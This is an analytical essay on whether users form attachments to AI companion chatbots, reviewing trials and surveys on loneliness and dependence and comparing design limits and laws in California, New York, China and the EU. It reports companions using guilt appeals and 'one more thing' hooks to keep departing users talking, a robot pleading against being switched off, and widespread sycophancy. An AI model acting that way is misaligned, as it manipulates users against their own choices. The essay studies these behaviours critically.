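If the court approves the sale of Character.ai, its users would be in the opposite position from Replika's users in 2023. An adult user should notice nothing on the day the platform changes hands. Her companion would have the same name, manner and memories, but a different company would be able to change them.

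## Whether the bond is attachment, and what it does to users

Grief over an altered chatbot doesn't by itself show that a user has an attachment relationship with it, since people also grieve for stolen rings. De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four markers of such a relationship. They keep the companion close, suffer when it is gone, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it to explore. He calls the evidence for the last marker tentative, and the evidence for the others has gaps too.

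### The four markers

As evidence of proximity maintenance, De Freitas cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to their companion every day, sometimes for hours. Some kept the app open while they worked, and others talked to it over lunch or before bed.

A daily habit is not enough to show attachment, since many people also read the news over lunch and before bed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. According to De Freitas, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial, though presumably none of the players was attached to them. Better evidence would be that users want their own companion in particular, and want it more when they are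 upset, as attachment theory predicts.

The evidence for separation distress is stronger, because users have mourned their companions after real updates. But those users had chosen a companion, and many cared enough to join a forum about it. Kirk and colleagues looked for distress among the British adults in their four-week trial, most of whom had no such history. Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how sad they felt when conversations ended. The average rose about two points a week, mostly because of a jump in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI.

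At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to it, and 44% did. Their average sadness rating was 66, compared with 36 among those who left without a goodbye. Some of this was probably good manners, since the coldest version of the AI also got a lot of goodbyes. In a separate study whose participants had talked to the AI only once, the odds of a goodbye were half as high, so politeness may not be the whole explanation. (The researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.)

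Users also turn to AI systems for comfort. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers that De Freitas cites, 12% had used an AI companion for emotional or mental health support. Of 1,006 Replika users surveyed in another study, all of them students, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them thinking about suicide, though nobody can know what they would have done without the app. In experiments, talking to a chatbot has relieved loneliness in the short term. De Freitas reports that people in a week-long study got this relief each day, but that it didn't build up from one day to the next.

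A secure base should help people do more in the rest of their lives. De Freitas's best evidence for this comes from a six-week trial he co-authored of a companion app designed to improve students' well-being. Students who got the app came to feel more connected to their university than students who did not. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the chatbot had no overall effect on people's relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike did report larger effects on how they dealt with other people, but they may also have been quicker to credit the chatbot with such effects.

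In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI system, while the others used AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation.

If the woman practises an apology with her chatbot and then rings her brother, the chatbot has helped her do something she was avoiding. But that doesn't make it a secure base in the attachment theorists' sense, because the participants in this experiment needed no bond with the AI, and a page of notes might have worked as well.

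De Freitas also takes his evidence for the four markers from different groups, including Replika users, teenagers and college students. The evidence suggests that each marker occurs in some users, but not that anyone shows all four toward the same companion.

A toddler shows the three best-supported markers toward a blanket: she keeps it near her, screams when it is missing and clutches it when she is upset. De Freitas counts objects among the things people can become attached to. So even if he is right that users are attached to their companions, that doesn't refute the comparison with a cherished object. A secure base would be better evidence of a difference, but he has the least evidence for that marker.

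### What the sceptics dispute

The sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by Impram, Szabo and colleagues, found no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction. The finding on addiction doesn't contradict De Freitas, who doesn't claim that companions are addictive. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with chatbots, so the remaining dispute is over how much more a connection needs to count as attachment.

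De Freitas asks whether users behave in ways that fit each of the four markers of attachment. A sceptic could reasonably ask for evidence of all four in the same person, lasting for months and directed at one companion that an equally capable one could not replace. The evidence so far does not meet that standard.

The two sides also cover different technologies. De Freitas writes about AI companions, while the reviewers considered robots as well as chatbots. If studies of machines like AIBO, the robot dog, find no true attachment, we can infer little from that about someone who has confided in Replika every night for two years. But De Freitas's evidence also covers dissimilar products, since a well-being app for students is not much like a romantic companion.

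Inconsistent measures make the dispute harder to settle. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of what it calls problematic AI use. Almost all were surveys, mostly taken at a single point in time, and more than half had student participants. Researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "reliance" in overlapping ways, and several never defined the term they chose. In one study, "reliance" meant an emotional bond.

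A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT depends on it differently from one who can't sleep without saying goodnight to it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some questionnaires may confuse these two kinds of dependence. Other questionnaires are addiction scales for smartphones or social media with the wording adapted. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid category at all.

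### What attachment questionnaires can show

In 2025 Fan Yang and Atsushi Oshio published the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which measures attachment to AI using two standard dimensions of adult attachment, anxiety and avoidance. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes people who are anxious toward AI as needing emotional reassurance from it and fearing that its response will be inadequate. It describes avoidant people as uncomfortable with closeness to AI and preferring to keep their distance.

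The scale may help distinguish between users who talk to the same chatbot equally often but differ in how much they worry when its replies seem lukewarm.

Anxiety and avoidance scores alone can't establish that a user is attached to an AI, because low scores could reflect either security or indifference. In research on couples, a person who scores low on both is considered securely attached. But someone who uses a chatbot only to convert ounces into grams would presumably also score low on both, because she has no fear that it will let her down emotionally and no closeness to feel uncomfortable about. A single round of answers also couldn't show whether anxiety toward AI makes people lonely or loneliness makes them anxious.

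*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (Lakhan, 2026) describes another questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto tested on 1,259 people. It has separate scores for feeling close to an AI, using it in place of human contact, and treating it with moral regard. Lonelier people scored higher on using AI in place of human contact, but not on attachment overall. If this finding holds up, the strength of someone's feelings for a chatbot is a poor guide to whether they are lonely, and asking whether it has replaced their contact with people would be more useful.

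### When researchers ask people to talk to AI

To find out how talking to AI affects people, researchers need to randomly assign some people to talk to it and others not to. Few studies have done this, and their results conflict.

The largest such trial is the French one that left people lonelier, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026). They asked half the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI users also became less satisfied with their lives and lower in mood than the others, and ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time each week seeing friends and family in person.

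Because the instruction was assigned at random, we can say that it caused these changes, but it's less clear that AI did. No participants were told to write about their personal life in a diary every day for comparison, so the harm might have come from dwelling on their troubles rather than from talking to an AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that in some cases the conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination". People who are told to talk to an AI may also react differently from those who want to.

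In Guingrich and Graziano's smaller trial, people who chatted with a companion did not differ measurably in loneliness from people who played word games, but with 183 participants the trial could easily have missed a small effect. Canadian students who texted the chatbot Sam for two weeks did no better than students who wrote a sentence a day. The well-being app in De Freitas's trial reduced loneliness compared with no app, and loneliness reportedly fell among nearly 1,000 older adults who talked to a chatbot in a New York pilot programme. The effect probably depends a good deal on which product people use and whether they have anyone else to talk to.

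The best-known trial of ChatGPT can't answer this question, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

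The assigned conditions, including whether people typed or talked, made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four, but the trial can't show whether heavy use harms people, because the researchers didn't assign how much each person used it. Someone having a miserable month might well talk to ChatGPT more and see friends less.

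### What happens when people choose for themselves

A study that follows people over time can at least show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part and that 26% to 30% of them were using chatbots socially at any given time, for example for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

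People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and those who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The evidence that isolation and chatbot use reinforce each other depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still turned to chatbots more, but using chatbots did not reliably leave them less connected.

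Dunn thinks the broader measure captures something more stable, which a chatbot is less likely to change. Or the second half of the circle may not be real. Fewer than half the participants completed all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. The panel included many people who made no social use of chatbots, but the researchers hadn't assigned them to avoid it, so the panel can't show cause.

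*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had already chosen to use Character.AI, and 237 of them shared their chats, which averaged nearly 2,000 messages per person. People who used Character.AI for companionship had lower well-being than other users.

In its account of the research, Stanford (2026) says that confiding in chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The survey can't show that confiding was the cause, because all the participants already used Character.AI, and unhappy people may be more likely to go there for company. The categories are also rough. According to the 2026 journal version's supplement, users had to name one primary use from a list that included productivity, entertainment and relationships. Someone who flirts with a fictional character every evening could truthfully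 have picked either of the last two.

### Making the same model warmer

Kirk and colleagues' trial is the best evidence on whether an AI system's manner can create a bond. In the numbers that a version of Llama uses to represent text, the researchers found a pattern that corresponds to seeking a relationship. They added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern while the model generated its replies. This produced five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer ones joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed more interest in the user over time.

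Each participant talked to one randomly chosen version throughout, for five to ten minutes at a time. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warm versions compared with cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was in the first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was in the twentieth | 4 points higher |
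| How helpful it was over the month | No reliable difference |
| Feeling understood by it and connected to it | 10 points higher |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14 points higher |

Because participants were randomly assigned, these differences come from the model's manner and not from some people's preference for warm chatbots. The comparison with a cherished object doesn't easily explain this. The account of possessions explains a bond by what the owner has done with the thing over time, but everyone in this trial had the same schedule of conversations with much the same software, and their attachment differed because the researchers had set it to behave differently.

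The effects on attachment were largest for a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put people off. Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that a typical 2025 model was already a little over halfway from neutral to the warmth that had the largest effects.

Warm versions of the AI improved people's mood more than cold ones immediately after a conversation, but this advantage shrank as the weeks passed. After a month, warmth had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being. People who talked about emotional and personal matters ended up slightly worse off emotionally than people who discussed politics, but the difference (0.06 of a standard deviation) was too small for most people to notice.

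Every participant in the main trial talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether even the cold version was better or worse than not talking to one. People in the separate study had only one conversation in the month, so they are the closest thing to a group without AI. Main-trial participants who talked about their emotions for a month had about the same emotional health as this group, while those who talked about politics had slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may waste time people could spend on something more useful, rather than harm them directly. That is plausible, but participants were not randomised between the two studies.

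### When attachment becomes dependence

*Emotional dependence* means relying on something for mood or reassurance so much that a person loses control of the habit or other parts of life suffer. The woman may talk to her chatbot every night and miss it badly when it changes, but she isn't dependent on it if she sleeps well and still sees her brother. She might be dependent if she talks to it until three in the morning before work, resolves to stop, and does the same the next night.

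Lakhan, a neurologist, proposes separate measures for the strength of the attachment, the person's ability to adjust it, and its consequences. Otherwise researchers may define a harmful attachment as one that disrupts sleep, and then report that harmful attachment is linked to poor sleep. He doesn't think heavy use, romantic language or grief after an update is enough to show that something is wrong. A companion may be especially valuable to someone who has trouble leaving the house, and a person who relies on AI to write letters may be distressed to lose it even if they feel no bond with it.

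Kirk and colleagues checked whether people came to want the AI more while liking it less, a warning sign of dependence. Gamblers and heavy drinkers can reach this state. Over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while finding the AI less likeable and engaging. The researchers estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. They estimate one more for every 11 who discuss emotional matters with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

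These figures are not rates of addiction. Someone could fit the pattern by becoming a little sadder and a little more bored in the last week, even if they slept as well as before. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also commonly fades in human relationships as attachment grows. They were worried because people's sense of being understood also fell, by nearly two points a week, whereas in a good friendship it would usually increase.

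Studies of who becomes dependent are mostly correlational. Dagnino and colleagues found that emotionally dependent users tend to be lonelier, more anxious about attachment and more inclined to see AI as human. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who trusted the chatbot more and were drawn to it as a friend reported more dependence on it. These feelings and attitudes could lead to dependence or result from it, and people who already depend on something have a reason to think well of it.

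### Harm from things and harm from chatbots

The known harms of attachment to objects are mostly hoarding and overspending. A man who hoards may lose the use of his kitchen, and someone who buys clothes to cheer herself up may be unable to pay her rent. In both cases, the harm comes from acquiring or keeping too many things, and cherishing a single object, such as a watch, rarely causes any.

Researchers report or suspect three harms from using AI: loneliness, less time with other people and difficulty stopping. A bond with a single AI companion could cause all three, because conversation with it can fill an evening. Someone who looks at her grandmother's watch for a moment still has time for other people.

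The evidence for this contrast is thin. No study seems to have compared how often people come to harm from objects and from AI systems. Psychologists have run several month-long trials of chatbots but have hardly looked for loneliness in people who cherish a watch or a plush toy, so objects may seem safer partly because their effects have been studied less. The most serious reports about AI are individual cases, including the deaths of young users that led to the lawsuits Kirk and colleagues mention. These cases are good reason to investigate, but we can't tell from them how common the danger is. Nor can we tell how often Replika helps from the 30 students who credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

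Researchers know least about committed users, the people this comparison is mainly about. The trials mostly gave ordinary adults or students a few weeks with an AI they had no history with, and the surveys of committed users can't separate cause from effect. Researchers can't ethically assign someone a two-year bond, but they could ask people who already have one to take a month off, randomly choosing who stops first, as economists have done with Facebook. If those who stopped slept better and saw more of their friends, that would be evidence that the companion had been interfering with their sleep and friendships. If they were miserable, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might be missing a source of support or going through withdrawal from dependence.

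## Which design limits the differences support

If the battery in the woman's watch overheats and burns her wrist, she can sue the company that made it. A jeweller who sells her a plated watch as solid gold has broken advertising law. If a new watch stops after a month, she can demand a repair under the warranty. None of these rules is about attachment, and they have worked well enough for people who cherish their watches.

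Such rules apply to chatbots too. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, the attorney general of Texas has investigated Character.AI and other companies for allegedly suggesting that their chatbots offer legitimate mental health care. In the European Union, data protection law entitles the woman to a copy of the messages she typed, and usually lets her make the company erase them. But these rules mostly deal with defects, false claims and data leaks, and a chatbot can keep her up too late even when it works as its maker intended.

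### What ordinary law leaves out

Americans who sue over harm from a chatbot rely mostly on tort law, under which courts make people and companies pay for injuries they wrongly cause. A user might claim that the company designed the chatbot carelessly, that the product was defective, or that the company failed to warn her it could be addictive. *Harmful Traits* recounts that courts have mostly rejected similar claims against makers of video games, fast food and social media, although several courts have recently treated failure to warn as a possible ground for liability. Gamblers who sue casinos for exploiting their addiction rarely win damages.

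A user whose only injury is emotional has an even harder case, because she would have to show that the company knowingly disregarded an obvious risk of severe emotional harm and that a civilised community would find its conduct intolerable. Making someone feel guilty about going to bed falls far short of that standard.

European consumer law comes closer to her complaint about an altered chatbot. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, a company that makes a service more than slightly worse for a customer has to tell the customer in advance, and the customer can cancel free of charge within 30 days. The company can avoid cancellations by letting customers keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot that has become curt counts as worse under the directive. Even if it does, the right to cancel does little for someone who was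 afraid of losing the chatbot.

A design limit is worth having if the feature it restricts can harm people in a way that ordinary law doesn't prevent, and if the limit does more good than harm. A difference between chatbots and watches doesn't by itself justify a special rule.

| Feature | How it could harm | Proposed limit | Evidence for the limit | What users would lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Constant agreement makes people surer they are right and less willing to make up | Train the system to disagree when it should | Experiments show the harm after short conversations | Some pleasant flattery |
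| Memory | Unwelcome reminders, and a record that others could read | Let users see, correct and delete what the system keeps | Interviews show the problem, but memory did not make people feel closer in a five-day trial | Continuity, if they delete a lot |
| Apparent care | Stronger attachment, and perhaps less time with people | Reminders that it is a machine, or a plainer manner | Warmth increased attachment but made no detectable difference to well-being after a month | Short-term comfort and the sense of being heard |
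| Apparent need | Guilt about leaving, and longer conversations | No pleas, guilt or restraint when the user says goodbye | Manipulative replies kept people talking, and one companion app never used them | Some drama in role-play |
| The maker's power to alter the persona | Grief, and exposure to the company's interests | Notice, temporary access to the old version, and a plan for closure | Offering the original back reduced mourning over an imagined update | Quick improvements and safety fixes |

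### Guilt appeals at goodbye

De Freitas thinks attachment to AI companions can do people good, and he does not want to prevent it. He would keep the companions' constant availability, validation and empathic replies, but remove guilt appeals, simulated distress when a user leaves, and role-played restraint such as seizing the user's wrist. He would also remove abrupt updates and unreliable responses to a crisis, because they mean users cannot depend on the companion for comfort. He suggests that auditors check whether each feature draws on the user's wish for comfort or their urge to give comfort, and whether it supports the user or makes it harder for them to leave.

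*Harmful Traits* similarly recommends that companions avoid expressing fear, suffering or vulnerability by default. It cites an experiment in which a small humanoid robot fearfully objected when some participants tried to switch it off. They left it on more often than participants whose robot didn't object, and many said they had felt compassion for it. These results fit De Freitas's account of the caregiving system better than the results of Jessie's plea did. But participants gave up nothing by leaving the robot on, whereas staying in a conversation can take up an evening.

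Most users would lose little under a ban. A companion could reply "Enjoy your time with friends!", the sort of line *Harmful Traits* suggests. Fans of melodrama would lose more. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", and some people presumably chose him because he was possessive. The paper allows exceptions for virtual pets that people want to look after, if the benefits clearly outweigh the harm, and for systems that their designers believe have moral status. A further exception could reasonably cover adults who deliberately pick a jealous character, provided the character stops begging them to stay when they really want to leave.

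The rule has to cover anything that delays a user who has said goodbye, not only appeals to guilt. In the farewell experiments, people stayed longest when the companion hinted that it had one more thing to say.

China has had a rule of this kind since 15 July 2026, when its measures on human-like AI services took effect. The law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates the measures in full into Japanese. Article 19 requires providers to offer an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep the user there. On a plain reading, replying with "I need you" or "one more thing" would break this rule.

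An early version of SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said the bill targeted engagement strategies that manipulate users emotionally. The law the governor signed in October 2025 does not include that requirement.

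From 1 January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will restrict manipulative tactics such as messages that simulate abandonment. These restrictions protect only minors, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026), but the farewell experiments were on adults.

### Reminders that it is a machine

Lawmakers have been much more willing to require reminders. New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), a section of state law, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The notice at the start is required no more than once a day. California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose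 that the chatbot is AI and remind the minor every three hours to take a break.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't real corrects a false belief that many attached users don't hold. The Reddit user who felt guilty about pursuing someone at school already knew this. The Bennett School of Public Policy's opinion piece *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn't noticed* (2025) expresses doubt that disclosure will do much, and quotes someone who said of an AI companion, "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her".

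Reminders could also backfire. In experiments, people felt less heard by a reply when they believed it came from AI, so repeated notices may make a conversation less comforting. Someone who is miserable at two in the morning may feel worse after a pop-up reminder that nobody is there. However, the effect in those experiments was modest, and a person who sees the same notice every night for a year will probably stop reading it.

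The three-hour interval also misses a lot of use. If the woman talks to her chatbot for forty minutes before bed, she will never get the second notice, however attached she is.

China's rules require providers to make clear to every user that they are dealing with AI, and to display a prominent warning that AI generated the conversation if a user shows signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use, which at least tells people something they may not have noticed.

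*Harmful Traits* cites experiments in which people who limited social media to 30 minutes a day for three weeks became less lonely and depressed, and people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks felt better. Those people reduced their use, whereas a chatbot user can dismiss a reminder with one tap. A clear disclosure at the start takes almost no effort and prevents outright deception, but the case for repeating it every few hours is much weaker.

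### A plainer manner

Kirk and colleagues' trial comes closest to testing a limit on warmth. People who used colder versions of the model became less attached to it but also felt less understood. A general rule against warmth would deprive every user of some comfort to prevent a harm that the trial could not detect in the average user.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* proposes a milder limit, which is to draw the companion as a cloud, because people know that clouds don't last and are unlikely to fall in love with one. In the Reddit posts the paper analyzes, users who gave their companion a human name and called it a partner tended to describe more intense grief. They may have done so because they were already attached, in which case a different drawing wouldn't have helped. The paper also cites evidence that the quality of an interaction matters more to people's well-being than what the companion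 looks like. If so, someone could still get very attached to a companion drawn as a cloud if its replies were kind.

Flattery is a better target for design limits than warmth. *Harmful Traits* cites an evaluation that found sycophancy in about 58% of tested interactions with major language models, even in mathematics and medicine. The paper recommends that companions voice gentle disagreement when appropriate and respond to abuse with measures such as a short timeout. Gentle disagreement is compatible with De Freitas's wish to keep validation, because a companion can validate users without agreeing with them.

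This is hard to write into law. Article 8 of China's measures forbids providers from catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their relationships with other people, but it does not define "excessively". An auditor could make the idea more precise by giving a chatbot the woman's account of the quarrel in one conversation and her brother's in another. If the chatbot tells both that they were entirely right, it is flattering at least one of them.

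### Control over memory

Restricting memory would probably do little to weaken attachment, since people in the five-day trial felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered them. The better reason for letting users control memory is that a system can bring up a painful subject at the wrong moment or keep a note that somebody else might read.

Article 16 of China's measures lets users copy and delete past interaction data, such as chat records. Providers need a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and generally may not pass interaction data to third parties without clear consent. The article does not mention the notes that a system writes about its user. A right to delete chats would be of limited use to the woman if the note about her brother survived, so the limit should explicitly cover such notes.

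*Harmful Traits* raises the concern that users could have too much control over a companion. If they can return it to an earlier state, they may erase every disagreement and never practise making up. Some might become anxious about making its development perfect. The paper takes these concerns from a Ted Chiang story and acknowledges that the effects are difficult to predict. They are a reason to watch how people use such controls, but not a good enough reason to stop the woman from deleting a note about her own family.

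### Notice and old versions

*"Death" of a Chatbot* recommends that companies assess how users are likely to experience an update before releasing it. They could then phase the update in, run the old and new models side by side for a while, or let the companion acknowledge the coming change. Users should be able to export records of the relationship in a format they can open elsewhere.

The paper's own evidence complicates that last proposal. Users who thought their companion could still be recovered often tried repeatedly to fix it. One kept archives of old conversations and fed them into new systems, only to see the companion "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". An export gives people something to remember the companion by, but it also gives them material for another failed attempt to restore it.

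Keeping the old version running avoids some of this, because the user doesn't have to rebuild anything. Offering the old version also eased mourning in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment with imagined updates. But if the company will switch it off in six months, the offer may only postpone the grief, and nobody in the experiment had to go through that later loss.

Old versions also cost money to run, and some have faults that a company ought to fix. Keeping GPT-4o for the users who loved it would have meant keeping a model with a reputation for flattery. If a chatbot has started encouraging people to hurt themselves, its maker should change it immediately. A sensible rule would require companies to give notice of planned changes to a persona and temporary access to the old one, except when there is an urgent safety problem.

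Companies also need a plan for closure, and *Harmful Traits* recommends that they publish it at launch, before anyone is attached. The plan might include insurance to keep the servers running, a binding promise to release the code, or a handover to another organisation. Such a plan might have helped the users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in 2023. But a handover also gives the new organisation users' secrets, and the paper separately warns that someone could copy a companion and threaten to mistreat the copy. Any plan to preserve companions therefore has to specify who will hold the users' conversations.

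### Planned endings

*Harmful Traits* quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and who wanted to be sure it would not "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever". The paper proposes giving some companions natural endings. A companion might gradually become more independent, or its story might conclude. Some Tamagotchis already worked this way. One that was raised successfully found a partner and left, which was easier on children than finding it dead.

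*"Death" of a Chatbot* turns the idea into screens a company could adapt. After a user with social anxiety contacts a friend, the app invites them to think about ending the AI relationship. In another version, the companion proposes the ending and tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me". The app then reviews what the user has achieved and helps them write to someone they know.

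The designers took this approach partly because Reddit users who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure more easily than those whose companion had changed. One who left had set strict rules, including "no 'one last message'", and kept to them. But these people had chosen to leave, and perhaps they were ready to. Users lose that choice when the company schedules the ending. A user whose companion says it is time to part might feel much as Replika's users did in 2023, when their companions seemed to reject them.

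The designs had not been tested on users when the paper was published. The paper acknowledges that some people may have no accepting community to move on to, and it warns against paternalism. These screens are a good way to help someone who has decided to leave, but the evidence doesn't support making anyone leave.

### The rules in force

American and Chinese lawmakers define the products they regulate differently. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of SB 243, covers systems that are "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, most smart speakers, and video game characters that can talk only about the game. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition even though OpenAI sells it as an assistant.

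New York's law excludes systems used primarily for efficiency, research or technical assistance, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The maker of a general assistant could argue that its product belongs in that group. This matters because most Americans who use chatbots for personal purposes use ChatGPT, which is a general assistant. China's measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and sustain an emotional interaction, and they exempt work assistants and study tools that do not.

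Both American laws concentrate on suicide and self-harm. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they make referrals. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out a similar duty to detect and respond to suicidal users. These duties could save lives, but they would make just as much sense for a chatbot that nobody was attached to.

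China goes further by barring providers, under Article 10, from making it a goal of the service to replace people's social contact, control their psychology or induce dependence. Providers must also carry out a safety assessment when they launch a service, change it substantially through new technology, or reach a million registered users. *Just Security* points out that emotional dependence isn't a separate item in that assessment, so a regulator might have to infer it from data such as how long people use the service.

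The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems generally and has no category for companions. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm by using manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, or by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. If a guilt appeal makes the woman lose half an hour's sleep, that would hardly count as significant harm. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

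The Bennett School's article criticizes the Act for focusing its prohibitions on workplaces and schools. That is true of the ban on emotion recognition, which is also limited to biometric data such as faces and voices, but the ban on manipulation applies everywhere.

| Feature | California | New York | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | No rule on flattery | No rule on flattery | No excessive catering that induces dependence | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
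| Memory | No rule | No rule | Users can copy and delete past conversations | No specific rule; data protection law applies |
| Apparent care | Disclosure if people would be misled; regular reminders for minors | Disclosure and reminders for everyone | Disclosure, time reminders and dependence warnings | Disclosure unless obvious |
| Apparent need | No rule on farewells | No rule on farewells | No obstructing a user who wants to leave | Only manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
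| Power to alter the persona | No rule | No rule | Advance notice if the service ends | No rule on changes of personality |

None of the four requires a company to warn users before it changes a companion's personality, or let them keep the old one. Article 20 of China's measures requires notice before a service stops, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible, but sets no minimum notice period. On this point, the EU's general directive on digital services may protect the woman better than any of the laws written for AI.

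The penalties differ too. A Californian who suffers an injury because an operator broke the law can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New Yorkers cannot sue under their law, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The highest fine under China's measures themselves is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000, or twice New York's daily maximum), for violations that harm someone's life or health. Chinese regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which probably worries companies much more than the fine.

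### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI noticed the issue before most regulators did. In a 2024 safety document on GPT-4o, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), it reported that early testers had told the model things like "This is our last day together". The company thought such bonds might help lonely people but could reduce their need for human company.

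In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users, then more than a million people, showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Under its published guidelines, models should support users' ties to other people and avoid language that could encourage isolation or reliance. These policies address apparent care and apparent need, and unlike New York's law, they clearly apply to a general assistant.

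OpenAI has promised less about changes. After the company restored GPT-4o in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that users would get plenty of notice if it ever retired the model. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users about two weeks' notice when it retired the model the following February.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows Claude to give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives, not out of compulsion. It also says reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

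In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, even after retiring it. Among its reasons were that some users value particular models and that the models might have interests. Keeping the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but doesn't let users talk to it in the meantime.

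Both companies can revise these policies whenever they like, so a promise not to misuse the power to alter a persona depends on the company that has that power.

### Adults, comfort and children

Adults form many attachments that other people think unwise. Nobody limits how attached a man may be to his boat, even if he spends every weekend on it and his wife resents it. If he would rather spend his evenings with a chatbot, he can fairly ask why a legislature should interfere.

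*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American and Chinese policy based on China's draft rules and finds roughly this view behind the American laws. In the American approach, users decide what form an artificial relationship takes and accept the consequences, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese policy treats users as vulnerable and aims to build social values into the product.

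The autonomy objection is much stronger against some limits than others. A compulsory ending or a ban on warmth would take away something an adult has chosen. A ban on pleading leaves him free to talk as long as he likes and removes pressure he may not have asked for. Notice of changes, access to an old version and control over memory all give him more choice than he has now. Someone who cares about autonomy has good reason to support them.

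*Harmful Traits* adds that people can want something and also want to stop wanting it, like a smoker who asks for a cigarette while trying to quit. A product that serves only the immediate wish may not be respecting the person's choice. This argument is risky, because anyone can claim to know what somebody else really wants. It would be safer to ask users. For example, a companion app could let them set a bedtime in advance or decide whether the companion may message them first.

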